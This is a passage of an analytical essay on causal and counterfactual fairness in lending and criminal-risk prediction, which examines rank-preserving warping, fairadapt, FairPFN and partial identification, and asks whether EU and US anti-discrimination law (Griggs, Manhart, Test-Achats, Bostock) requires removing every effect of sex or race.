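Both scores fail the FiND standard because they are wrong about merit. On the sliding scale of 1,000 euros per point above 50, Ruth should be able to borrow 35,000 euros and Emil 15,000. With a constant score of 70%, each can borrow 20,000, so the bank treats unequals equally. Bothmann and colleagues show that when treatment always rises or always falls with merit, it is fair only if the score matches each person's FiND merit. The constant score fails as an estimate of merit, but the same loans would be fair on this account if a society decided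 that everyone should be able to borrow 20,000 euros regardless of merit.

Kusner and colleagues say that their definition deliberately leaves out how good a prediction is. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, notes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that a coin flip could satisfy it. Silva regards counterfactual fairness as a constraint on which information a prediction may use, and developers are then supposed to find the most accurate prediction within it. This answers much of the complaint about constant scores, since a developer looking for accuracy would not choose one.

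However, even the most accurate permitted prediction can differ from FiND merit. In the lending example, a woman's real chance is 60 + U and a man's is 75 + U. If half of the past borrowers are women, the prediction from U alone with the smallest squared error is the average, 67.5 + U. If four fifths are men, it is 72 + U. With a cut-off of 70%, Clara and Jonas are both refused in the first case and both accepted in the second. Only the share of men among past borrowers has changed, so the composition of the data, rather than society, in effect sets the baseline.

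### "We're all equal" and "what you see is what you get"

The FiND world also resembles an idea that does not use causal diagrams. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian distinguish between the "construct space" of people's true characteristics, which nobody can observe directly, and the "observed space" of recorded features that stand in for them. For example, a university might care about applicants' intelligence but have only their test results.

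Friedler and colleagues describe two opposing worldviews, or beliefs about how the two spaces relate. According to "what you see is what you get", records reflect people's true characteristics fairly accurately, so a difference between groups in the data reflects a real difference. According to "we're all equal", the groups are essentially alike in the construct space, and the differences in the data come from distorted measurement. Leininger and colleagues explain that a decision-maker with the second worldview should want the target to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. The target is also independent of the attribute in the FiND world, as long as nothing else influences both.

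Unlike "we're all equal", which is a claim about how people are, the FiND world rests on a stipulation about how to treat them. Clara's file contains no measurement error. She really does earn 40,000 euros and is less likely to repay than Jonas. Someone who believes that "what you see is what you get" would be right about both facts and could still accept the FiND world, because the stipulation is that these differences should not count.

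The two ideas are therefore open to different kinds of argument. If a more careful test of ability found the same gap between two groups as the old one, that would be evidence against "we're all equal" but not against the FiND world, whose supporters need not deny the gap. They do need a moral reason for disregarding it, though, which someone who thinks the gap is a measurement error does not.

Leininger and colleagues blur this distinction when they say equal base rates can be normatively justified if we presume that the real differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data. The FiND world doesn't depend on that presumption. Women live longer than men on average, perhaps partly for biological reasons, but a society could still decide that sex should not affect the price of a pension.

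Independence between groups is also too weak to guarantee a FiND world. If being a man raised the chance of repayment by 10 points for half of all men and lowered it by 10 points for the other half, men and women would repay at the same rate, although sex would affect every man's prospects. Kusner and colleagues similarly warn that fairness criteria that consider only average effects could hide strong discrimination in both directions.

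### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Demographic parity is such a comparison between groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness adds almost nothing to it. If they are right, a developer could skip causal diagrams and just equalise the rates between groups.

Rosenblatt and Witter first show that a counterfactually fair prediction satisfies demographic parity. Background factors such as U have the same distribution in every group, so a score like 75 + U does too. They then take any prediction that satisfies parity and make it counterfactually fair by defining the prediction itself as the background factor, so that changing someone's group leaves it unchanged. They say that they are choosing the causal model themselves, and they acknowledge an earlier result that parity does not guarantee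 counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given in advance.

This second step is hard to accept. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a university that satisfies demographic parity by admitting equal proportions of men and women, but gives the women's places only to those who faced fewer barriers. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction would treat admission as a background trait of the applicants, even though it depends on the barriers they faced.

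Silva's reply makes the point mathematically, with normally distributed features, but incomes give a simpler example. Suppose half of women earn 30,000 euros and half earn 50,000, while half of men earn 40,000 and half earn 60,000. A bank scores people by how many thousand euros they earn above or below the average for their sex. Half of each group scores +10 and half scores −10, so the score satisfies demographic parity.

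Whether the bank is counterfactually fair depends on what the high-earning women would earn as men. If they would still be high earners, their scores stay at +10 and the bank passes. If the talents that pay well for a woman pay badly for a man, and the other way round, every score changes sign and the bank fails. The income data are identical in both cases, and even an experiment that assigned sex at random could not distinguish them, because nobody observes the same person's income both as a woman and as a man. Parity therefore implies counterfactual fairness only if we add a strong assumption about how individuals' prospects in one group relate to their prospects in the other.

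Silva accepts the first half of the argument for simple cases like the lending example, but not in general. Suppose marital status is a protected attribute and a lender's score uses only age. Changing whether someone is widowed doesn't change their age, so the score is counterfactually fair. But widowed people are older on average, so their scores differ from other people's and demographic parity fails.

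Rosenblatt and Witter also ran experiments in which two simple methods for achieving parity did better than three algorithms for counterfactual fairness on several data sets. These results do little to settle the dispute. Rosenblatt and Witter used fairness through unawareness in place of one of the three algorithms, arguing that features unaffected by protected attributes hardly exist in practice. Silva objects that counterfactual fairness was designed to replace that approach. An algorithm can also do poorly because it used the wrong causal model, which would be little evidence against the definition of counterfactual fairness.

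*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats the claim of equivalence without qualification, even though the reply had already been published. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) is more careful and proves only that, in its admissions example, counterfactual fairness implies parity if there is no confounding.

Under the causal model in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026), counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity within each level of ability. For example, a school with 100 girls and 100 boys, half of each with high ability, might give top marks to the 50 most able boys and the 50 least able girls. It would achieve demographic parity overall but not among students of equal ability, so its marking would not be counterfactually fair.

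They avoid Silva's problem about individuals by treating part of what happens to a student as chance. When they imagine a girl as a boy, they keep her ability but redraw her luck at random, so they don't need to know how her particular luck would have carried over. But they have to assume that ability has the same distribution among girls and boys, and that a known formula can recover it from the student's sex and recorded features. Their result is compatible with Silva's because it also relies on causal assumptions, and it doesn't support the idea that equal overall rates are enough.

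The same difficulty affects the FiND world. In the last income example, with men as the baseline, a woman who earns 50,000 euros has a 70% chance of repaying in the real world. If her advantage over other women would carry over to a man's circumstances, her FiND merit is 85%. If it would turn into a disadvantage, her FiND merit is 65%, and the bank should refuse her a loan that it would have given her in the real world. Loan records fit both figures equally well, so anyone estimating FiND merit from data has to assume something about how people's relative positions carry over.

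## Building an approximation of the fair world from data

In *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker estimate a woman's prospects in the FiND world from a bank's records by assuming that she would keep her rank. If she earns more than 80% of comparable women, she would earn more than 80% of all comparable people in the FiND world. They alter the records on this assumption, a step they call warping. The altered records form the warped world, which is only as close to the FiND world as the data and the assumptions allow.

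### Warping one woman's record

Suppose a bank's causal diagram has arrows from sex and age to income, and from sex, age and income to repayment. Maria, a past borrower, is 35 and earns 2,300 euros a month. With men as the baseline, the bank warps her income in five steps:

1. It fits two models that predict income from age, one to the women in its records and one to the men. For a 35-year-old, the women's model predicts 2,000 euros and the men's model 3,000.
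2. It calculates each person's residual, which is their actual income minus the prediction for their own group. Maria's is 2,300 − 2,000 = 300.
3. It ranks her residual among the women's. Maria is at the 80th percentile, because 80% of the women have a residual of 300 or less.
4. It looks up the residual at the same percentile among the men, which is 450.
5. It adds this residual to the men's prediction for her age. Maria's warped income is 3,000 + 450 = 3,450 euros.

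Maria gains 1,150 euros, more than the 1,000-euro difference between the two predictions, because men's incomes vary more than women's in this example. A woman at the 20th percentile might move from 300 euros below the women's prediction to 450 below the men's and gain only 850. The bank doesn't change men's incomes, because men are the baseline, or anyone's age, because the diagram has no arrow from sex to age.

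The bank then follows the arrows to repayment, which it records as 1 or 0. Maria repaid, so her value is 1. The women's model predicted a 60% chance of repayment for someone of her age and real income, so her residual is 0.4. Suppose this is the 70th percentile of women's residuals, and the men's residual at that percentile is 0.15. The men's model predicts an 80% chance for someone of her age and warped income. Her warped repayment value is therefore 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95, which the bank rounds to 1. The bank had to warp her income first because this calculation uses her warped income. With more mediators, it would repeat the five steps for each one in the order of the arrows.

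Warping can also turn a default into a repayment. If 40% of women and 20% of men default, a woman at the 30th percentile has defaulted but a man at the same percentile has repaid, so her warped record will usually show a repayment. This follows from the definition of the FiND world, in which women default only as often as comparable men.

Strictly, the bank should compare Maria with other women of 35, but it may have records of only a few. As a shortcut, it subtracts the income the model predicts for each woman's age and ranks Maria's residual among those of women of all ages. This works only if residuals vary about equally at every age. If older women's incomes vary more, earning 300 euros more than predicted may be ordinary for a woman of 55 and exceptional for a woman of 25, but both would get the same rank.

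Yes-or-no outcomes never meet this condition. If two women default, one with a predicted 30% chance of repaying and the other with 80%, their residuals are −0.3 and −0.8, so the woman whose default was easier to foresee ranks higher. Warping may then change her default to a repayment and leave the more surprising default unchanged, only because of how the method ranks them.

After warping its records, the bank trains an ordinary prediction model on them, without the column for sex or any fairness constraint. When new applicants arrive, the bank warps the women's incomes before entering them into the model but enters the men's unchanged. Treating women and men differently in this way can conflict with legal bans on adjusting scores by group.

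### Simulations and fairadapt

Bothmann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compare warped records with real ones from the FiND world. In a simulation, researchers choose the equations and can generate data for both worlds, so they can compare warped records with simulated ones from the FiND world. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker ran 1,000 such simulations, each with 10,000 people for training and 1,000 for testing, 31% of them women. Their diagram contained sex, age, loan amount, savings and whether the person was a good credit risk.

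They also tested fairadapt, a method that Plečko and Meinshausen published in 2020. By their account, fairadapt gives each person a "fair twin" who belongs to the baseline group and keeps the person's rank. Both methods would match Maria to the man at the 80th percentile but estimate his income differently. fairadapt uses quantile regression forests, which combine many decision trees to estimate the whole spread of incomes among similar people. It doesn't require residuals to vary equally at every age, but it must estimate more from the same records.

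The table shows how many percentage points men's average predicted chance of being a good risk was above women's.

| | Real-world data | Warping | fairadapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagram, average | 11.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Correct diagram, middle 95% of runs | 9.7 to 12.8 | −1.5 to 1.2 | −2.7 to 2.9 |
| Wrong diagram, average | 17.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Wrong diagram, middle 95% of runs | 15.7 to 18.9 | 2.0 to 5.1 | 2.4 to 8.8 |

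With the correct diagram, both methods closed the gap on average. The main difference was that fairadapt's results varied about twice as much as warping's, though its average was slightly closer to zero. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker conclude that fairadapt reduced discrimination less, but the averages don't support this. Warping was also better at finding the people who had lost most. The rank correlation between estimated and true losses was 0.89 for warping and 0.81 for fairadapt, where 1 would mean an identical order.

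The comparison gave warping an advantage, though. Warping's models used the same kinds of equations that had generated the data, while fairadapt ran on its default settings and had to estimate their form from the data. A bank with real records wouldn't know which equations to use, so these results are little help in choosing between the methods.

For the wrong diagram, they let sex influence age in the simulated world but left that arrow out when warping. The method therefore left the resulting age difference between women and men uncorrected. Warping removed about four fifths of the gap. A bank that checked its warped model for demographic parity would have missed the remaining 3.6 points, because the share of favourable yes-or-no predictions was the same for women and men on average.

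### The COMPAS illustration

Bothmann and colleagues also warped ProPublica's records of defendants in Broward County. In their diagram, ethnicity influences the number of earlier offences on record, the severity of the charge and rearrest within two years, with age and gender as confounders. They took White defendants as the baseline and warped the records of everyone else.

Non-White defendants' predicted chance of rearrest fell by 9.2 points on average. The largest fall, from 83% to 30%, was for a 63-year-old man whose priors went from 23 to 15. However, predictions rose for 24% of non-White defendants, including a 54-year-old man without priors, whose prediction went from 15% to 22%.

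Warping left his number of priors at zero. His prediction changed because the new model gave priors much less weight, with a coefficient of 0.05 compared with 0.15 in the model trained on the original records, so a clean record helped him less. The lower weight also changed predictions for White defendants, whose records nobody had altered. A 52-year-old White man without priors went from 17% to 26%, and a 50-year-old White woman with 30 priors went from 94% to 53%.

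Bothmann and colleagues interpret these shifts as positive or negative discrimination in the real world, but this can't be right for White defendants. They are the baseline, so their chances in the FiND world are by definition the same as their real ones, and a shift of 41 points means that at least one of the two models is badly wrong about that woman. The same modelling error must also affect the figures for non-White defendants, so we can't conclude that 24% of them benefited from their ethnicity, or that the average of 9.2 points measures only what the others lost.

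Training a model only on White defendants would help to locate the error. With a White baseline, everyone in the FiND world follows the equations for White defendants, so this model should closely match the warped one. A coefficient for priors near 0.05 would mean the error came from the original model's use of one coefficient for everybody, while a coefficient of 0.15 would mean it came from the warping. Bothmann and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration and warn that a realistic diagram would be more complex.

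### Choosing a baseline

The bank could have lowered men's incomes to the women's level instead of raising Maria's. The choice of baseline also changes the level at which Clara and Jonas tie, which is 75% with men as the baseline, 60% with women and 67.5% with the midpoint. With a fixed cut-off of 75%, the bank lends to both of them if men are the baseline and to neither otherwise.

Bothmann and colleagues write that "all such baselines are equally valid" for neutral treatment. They are right that each baseline treats Clara and Jonas alike. When Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker reversed the direction of warping in their simulations, the general level of the predictions shifted but people stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. If a bank has money for exactly 100 loans and gives them to the highest-scoring applicants, a shift in level doesn't change who gets a loan.

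Many decisions, however, depend on a cut-off. Using White defendants as the baseline lowered predicted rearrest for non-White defendants. If non-White defendants had been the baseline, predictions for White defendants would probably have risen. Both choices are neutral between the groups, but a court that detains everyone above a fixed score would detain more people under a non-White baseline. A society could move the cut-off to compensate, but would then have to choose the baseline and the treatment function together.

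Even the order of applicants can depend on the baseline if sex affects how much other features matter. Suppose that among men, each step up in income adds 3 points to the chance of repayment and each step up in savings adds 1, while among women income adds 1 and savings adds 3. Paula is two steps above average in income and average in savings, while Karin is average in income and two steps above average in savings. Paula is 4 points ahead of Karin if men are the baseline, but 4 points behind if women are. If there is money for only one more loan, which of them gets it depends on the baseline, although both are women.

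The wrong that a society wants to correct can give it a reason to choose one baseline over another. If employers pay men what their work is worth and underpay women, it makes sense to use men's incomes as the baseline. If police overlook drug offences in White districts, race affects the White arrest rate too, so it would be odd to treat that rate as the one in a world where race has no effect.

Researchers have also chosen baselines for statistical reasons. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker recommend warping the smaller group to the level of the larger one, because more data make the estimates more precise. Generali Lince and colleagues, in their work on predicting students' grades, derive a weighted average of all groups:

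fair prediction = w<sub>1</sub>Q<sub>1</sub>(r) + w<sub>2</sub>Q<sub>2</sub>(r) + …

Here r is the student's rank among members of the same group with the same ability, Q<sub>1</sub>(r) is the predicted grade at that rank in group 1, and w<sub>1</sub> is that group's share of the population. No other counterfactually fair prediction has a smaller squared error.

Precision and small errors are good reasons for choosing an estimator, but they don't justify making Clara's chance of a loan depend on how many men are in the data. The baselines are "equally valid" only for comparing groups, because the choice of baseline changes how many people get loans or go to jail. Society should therefore choose the baseline, along with merit, the protected attributes and the treatment function.

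### Does a person's rank measure their merit?

Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker give three reasons for working with ranks: the resulting world contains no effect of sex on the target, nobody has to imagine changing a person's sex (an operation that some philosophers reject), and each woman keeps her own rank among women. Mathematically, preserving ranks is also the only way to give women the same distribution of incomes as men without any woman overtaking another.

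That property is desirable only if sex has not changed the order among women. Suppose that Anna and Beate would each earn 3,400 euros in a world where sex had no effect. Employers pay all women somewhat less than men, and mothers much less, but don't pay fathers less. Anna has no children and earns 2,900 euros, while Beate has two and earns 1,900. Anna is at the 90th percentile of women's earnings and Beate at the 40th. If men at those percentiles earn 3,700 and 2,800, warping gives the following result.

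| | Real income | Income without effects of sex | Warped income | Real loss | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2,900 | 3,400 | 3,700 | 500 | 800 |
| Beate | 1,900 | 3,400 | 2,800 | 1,500 | 900 |

Warping removes the gap between women and men as groups, but it leaves Beate 900 euros behind Anna, a gap that exists solely because employers penalise mothers. It also estimates that the two women lost similar amounts, when Beate lost three times as much. The method treats Beate's low rank as a reflection of her own merit, although discrimination is partly responsible for it.

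If the bank knows who has children, it can add parenthood to the diagram, compare Beate with other mothers and move her to the level of fathers. This works only for differences that appear in the records, so the bank can't correct for a woman's hostile manager or for parents who paid only for their sons' education.

The simulations could not reveal this problem because their FiND world kept women in the same order relative to one another. The researchers had created it by giving each woman the corresponding values from the men's distributions. The method's success at finding the women who had lost most therefore depends on the assumption that discrimination doesn't change that order.

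Ranks can also mislead if the groups entered the records in different ways. If a bank used to discourage women from applying, those who applied anyway may have been unusually strong candidates. Warping ranks each woman only against the other women who applied, so it would match the median woman in the bank's files with the median man even though she may be better qualified.

There is a fair argument for keeping ranks by default when nothing is known about how discrimination varies within a group, since every method has to assume something about this and keeping ranks is simpler and easier to explain than the alternatives. The default is hard to defend when there is evidence that discrimination falls mainly on mothers, or on dark-skinned members of an ethnic group.

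### What data can show about one person

Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker call their approach "quasi-individual" because nobody can observe one person's outcomes in both worlds. On a data set of 1,000 German loan applicants, warping raised one 22-year-old woman's predicted chance of being a good risk from 58% to 79%, mainly by changing her savings from small to not small. Warping and fairadapt used the same illustrative diagram and gave similar results for the groups, but they identified completely different women as the four most disadvantaged. Warping's four were all aged 20 to 22, while fairadapt's were aged 24 to 37. A bank that wanted to compensate the most disadvantaged applicants would therefore have paid different women depending on which method it used.

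An alternative is to report a range of values consistent with the data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents an algorithm for doing this. The algorithm searches for causal diagrams that fit the data and discards those that conflict with background knowledge, such as one in which a criminal record influences someone's age. It then samples thousands of complete causal models that could have produced the data, including models with unrecorded common causes. It calculates the effect of interest in each and reports the middle 95% of the results.

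They applied it to COMPAS scores, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. For women charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two priors, being male would have raised the chance of a high score by between 8 and 47 percentage points. For women charged with a felony who also had at most two priors, the effect was between −6 and +31 percentage points, so the data don't show whether being male would have raised or lowered their chance of a high score. These are averages for everyone with the same record, and the effect for any single woman is even less certain.

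Such ranges are often too wide for a decision. If a bank learns that an applicant's FiND chance is between 65% and 85%, it can't tell whether she reaches a cut-off of 70%. Warping would give the bank a single number, but the extra precision comes from the assumption about ranks rather than from the records.

Even these ranges depend on the diagram. Rho and colleagues inferred a diagram with no directed path from race to the COMPAS score, either direct or through priors, so the causal effect of race on the score is exactly zero. Black defendants were still about 25 percentage points more likely than others to have a high score. Rho and colleagues attribute this gap to unrecorded common causes of race and the score, and suggest that postcode might be one. Bothmann and colleagues' diagram does have arrows from ethnicity to priors and the charge, but it models rearrest rather than the score,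 so the two diagrams do not flatly contradict each other.

But the choice between such diagrams has large consequences. If a court warped the scores using Rho and colleagues' diagram, the scores and their 25-point gap would stay the same, because that diagram has no effect of race to remove. Rho and colleagues argue that such a gap in an algorithm's output should still count as unfair. The FiND world's definition does not cover this gap, because it refers only to what the protected attribute causes.

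A diagram can also have the right arrows but lack an important variable. Warping requires records of every common cause of the mediators and the target. In the earlier example with age as a confounder, a bank that didn't record age would give a woman 7 points for an extra 10,000 euros in warped income, when income itself adds only 5. She would get more points than in the FiND world, and the bank couldn't detect the mistake from its loan records.

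### Learning without a given diagram

Because so much depends on the causal diagram, a method that doesn't need one would be useful. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to remove the effects of a protected attribute from a table of data without being told what causes what. They generated about 1.5 million random causal models. From each, they drew a table of biased data and the outcomes the same people would have had if the arrows leaving the protected attribute were removed. The network learned to predict the fair outcomes from the biased table. To use it, a bank would supply its own records and specify which column is protected.

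In effect, the network averages over many possible causal explanations:

p(y<sub>f</sub> | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y<sub>f</sub> | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ

The left side is the probability of the fair outcome y<sub>f</sub> for a person with features x, given the biased table D. Each φ is a possible causal model. A model gets more weight if it makes the observed table likely, p(D | φ), and if models like it were common in the training data, p(φ).

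On 40% of 600 synthetic data sets, any competing method that did better on fairness or accuracy did worse on the other, even though some competitors had access to the true causal model. In data sets with fewer than 250 people, the protected attribute sometimes still shifted average predictions by as much as 20 points. On two real data sets, the law school survey and US census data on income, the remaining average effect was below 1 point. Predictions for individuals and their counterfactual twins differed by up to 5 points in the law school data and up to 20 in the census data. However, Robertson and colleagues needed a causal diagram to calculate these effects, and they had to assume one for the real data.

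The formula also implies that the network can't resolve causal questions the data leave open. If two causal models would produce the same table, p(D | φ) is equal for both, and their relative weight depends entirely on how often models of each kind appeared in the training data. A bank that uses FairPFN therefore still relies on the causal assumptions FairPFN's developers made when they generated random models. A loan officer or a court would find those assumptions much harder to examine than a causal diagram with five arrows.

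Some of these assumptions are restrictive. FairPFN handles only one protected attribute, which must have two values and must not be influenced by anything else. When Robertson and colleagues broke the last condition, the network behaved like an ordinary prediction model, which leaves the unfair effects in place. Rho and colleagues give an example in which birthplace influences race, and FairPFN would not warn a user with such data. In the law school data, removing the effect of race also made the predictions more strongly correlated with sex.

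FairPFN also depends on a baseline, because removing the protected attribute's arrows sets its contribution to zero. The two groups have arbitrary numerical values in the synthetic data, so zero could match one group's value, fall between the two or lie outside them. The user can't choose where the baseline falls, and a table of loan records contains no information about its position.

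## Does anti-discrimination law ask for this world?

Bothmann and colleagues think existing statutes specify which effects of sex a bank should disregard, something loan records can't show. They write that the FiND world "mirrors the demand of several laws" not to differentiate by protected attributes, and that removing only some effects does not meet the requirements of many current laws. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* makes the same claim, citing the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as an example, and concludes that it is "irrelevant" which path an effect takes. If that is right, a bank that lets Clara's sex count against her through her income is already breaking the law.

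### From "do not differentiate" to "undo the effects"

The argument is that the law forbids differentiating by sex, so two people who differ only in sex must count as equals. Sex also influences other things about them, such as income, so a fair decision must remove those influences too. Bothmann and colleagues support the last step by arguing that an attribute that doesn't exist can't cause anything, so deciding to disregard an attribute means disregarding its consequences too.

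A bank can disregard an applicant's sex without supposing that her sex has never affected her. A ban on using something does not automatically cover everything it caused. The law of evidence illustrates this. When American judges exclude evidence that police seized illegally, they usually also exclude whatever the police found because of it, unless the connection is too remote. Courts had to develop that extension, and its exceptions, case by case.

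Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination "based on any ground such as sex, race, colour" and many other listed grounds. Under Article 3 of the German Basic Law, nobody may be favoured or disfavoured because of sex, parentage, race, language, origin, faith or political opinions. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against an individual "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. All three provisions concern the basis on which someone acts, and none mentions the earlier effects of the attribute on a person's life.

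Article 21 also lists age, birth and property. If the Charter required a FiND world for every ground listed, a bank would have to imagine each applicant's chance of repayment in a world where wealth made no difference. Nobody reads the Charter that way. Defenders of the FiND world could answer that Bothmann and colleagues speak of "many" laws and leave the choice of protected attributes to society, so their claim might cover only sex and race. But Article 21 uses the same wording for all its grounds, so the reason for treating sex differently from property would have to come from outside the article.

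Bothmann and colleagues observe that few things in a person's life have a single cause, and that society has to negotiate who bears responsibility for which processes. This plausibly explains how people decide which effects of protected attributes to disregard, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law already requires us to disregard them all.

### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and justification

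More detailed laws do deal with effects. The EU's equality directives define direct discrimination as treating someone, on a ground such as sex, less favourably than another person in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies the rule and the means are appropriate and necessary. The close US counterparts are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

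The law protects different attributes in different settings. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues) tabulates the four main directives. Those on race and sex cover employment and the supply of goods and services, while the directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only working life. These directives therefore apply when a European bank charges women more, but not when it charges older customers more.

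Suppose Clara's bank lends only to people who earn at least 45,000 euros. It refuses Clara, who earns 40,000, and accepts Jonas, who earns 50,000. The rule doesn't mention sex, but it excludes more women than men. Regoli and colleagues rightly use income in lending as an example of both indirect discrimination and a legitimate business need. The law allows this kind of disadvantage if the bank can justify it, but in the FiND world the part of the income gap caused by sex may not count at all.

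The EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as a justification in *Bilka* (1986). A German department store had excluded most part-time staff, who were mainly women, from its pension scheme. The court held that the store had to show that the exclusion served a genuine business need, and was both suited to that need and necessary for it. Clara's bank could point out that each extra thousand euros of income raises the chance of repayment by one percentage point. A court might then ask whether another test, such as comparing the instalments with what an applicant has left after rent, would predict repayment equally well and exclude fewer women.

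Title VII has a similar structure. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion opposing the doctrine, describes three steps. A worker first shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which is unlawful unless business necessity justifies it. A removal firm could probably justify it, even though sex has a large effect on how much people can lift.

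The best precedent for the FiND world seems to be *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact. Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for its better jobs. Black workers in North Carolina, many of whom had attended segregated schools, met these requirements much less often than white workers. The Supreme Court ruled against the company although the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. Race had affected workers' schooling, and the Court did not let the company use requirements that extended this effect to access to jobs.

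It did so, however, because neither requirement had a significant relation to performance in the job. A diploma that doesn't predict performance is no part of a worker's real merit, so the company's treatment was descriptively unfair, in the vocabulary of Bothmann and colleagues, and we can see that without imagining another world. Judging by the FiND world differs from judging by real merit only when the diploma does predict performance, and in that case the employer can keep it under *Griggs*. A predictive requirement can still be unlawful if there is an equally good alternative, so the law requires more than accuracy, but far less than removing every effect of protected attributes.

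Even a paper from the FiND group uses this reasoning for a legal dispute. In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann and colleagues imagine how a bank might defend itself against Amina, a mortgage applicant. The bank argues that part of her disadvantage runs through her career path, which it considers a valid reason for a higher credit risk. Bothmann and colleagues look for the evidence of unlawful discrimination in what remains beyond "these admissible paths", so the legal standard in the example is path-specific fairness. A regulator in the same paper refuses to approve a system because a law, which they describe as fictitious, requires the privilege scores of protected groups to centre on zero.

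The law does sometimes forbid the use of a particular consequence of sex. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, so employers can't offer the usual justification. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, which member states had to write into national law by June 2026, forbids employers to ask applicants what they earned before. This keeps discrimination in past pay from carrying over into the next salary. It is about as close as EU legislation comes to the thinking behind the FiND world, but the directive only hides the old salary and doesn't require employers to estimate what each woman would have earned as a man and pay her accordingly.

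### When the statistics are true

Two well-known rulings seem to go further, because they forbid decisions based on accurate statistics about sex. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), women had to pay 14.84% more than men into a pension fund because they live longer on average and so collect more. The US Supreme Court accepted the statistics but still found a violation of Title VII, because the statute protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man. The Court wrote that even "a true generalization about the class" does not justify disqualifying someone it doesn't fit.

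The European case, *Test-Achats* (2011), concerned a directive that required insurers to charge men and women the same but let member states keep differences supported by accurate actuarial data. A Belgian consumer association challenged the exception, and the Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The Court reasoned more narrowly than the American court had. Because the directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes and aimed for equal premiums, an exception without a time limit worked against that aim and conflicted with the Charter.

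These rulings support the FiND world on one point. Even when a pension fund correctly predicts how long women will live, the law requires it to disregard part of what it knows. Legal fairness therefore can't simply mean treating people according to their real-world merit. In a FiND world, as under these rulings, an insurer that knew only its customers' sex would charge them all the same.

The two standards give different results once the insurer knows something else about the customer. The European Commission's guidelines after *Test-Achats* still allow insurers to price car insurance by engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size affects risk in its own right. Insurers may not use a driver's height or weight as a stand-in for sex. Suppose the median man drives a car with 110 kilowatts and the median woman one with 80. Under the guidelines, the median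 man pays a premium based on 110 kilowatts. In a FiND world with women as the baseline, he pays as if he drove an 80-kilowatt car, provided that sex caused the difference.

*Manhart* supports the same conclusion. The Court remarked that much of the difference in life expectancy might come from men's heavier smoking, but it did not suggest that a fund would have to disregard smoking as well. It also recognized that equal contributions would leave men worse off as a group, since they would collect for fewer years, and answered that even a completely neutral practice will have some disproportionate impact. A court that wanted to remove all effects of sex would hardly have accepted that impact. Both rulings support a ban on using sex, or things that only reveal it, but not a duty to recalculate everything sex has influenced.

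### What "but for" means in court

The phrase "because of" could still support reading the law this way, since it is about causes. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court considered whether firing someone for being gay or transgender violates Title VII. It applied the "but for" test, which counts something as a cause if changing it alone would change the outcome. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, imagined a male and a female employee, both attracted to men and otherwise alike in every relevant way. An employer who fires only the man for this attraction fires him because of his sex.

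Sex need not be the only cause. If a driver runs a red light and hits a car that failed to signal its turn, the accident has two "but for" causes, and a dismissal can also have more than one. A defender of the FiND world can try to apply this reasoning to Clara's loan. Had she been a man, she would have earned enough to get it, so on a literal reading the bank refused her because of her sex.

Gorsuch, though, compares Clara with Emil. He keeps everything except sex the same, while the literal reading lets Clara's income change along with her sex and so compares her with Jonas. The statute itself also supports his comparison. As the Office of Legal Counsel notes, an employer can plead business necessity against a claim of disparate impact, but not against one of intentional discrimination. If a decision were "because of" sex or race whenever either affected it through income or schooling,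 workers could bring almost any case of disparate impact as one of intentional discrimination, and employers could rarely use the defence that Congress wrote into the law.

Older rulings fit this reading. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company allegedly fired a 62-year-old man to stop his pension from vesting after ten years of service. The Court held that acting on years of service is not the same as acting on age, although the two tend to go together. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a trucking company had kept Black and Hispanic workers out of its long-distance jobs, and its seniority system preserved white drivers' advantage. The Court let the system stand even where it carried forward discrimination from before 1964, because Title VII expressly protects genuine seniority systems. Congress had considered this effect of past racism, with seniority as the mediator, and chosen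 to let it continue.

### Formal and substantive equality

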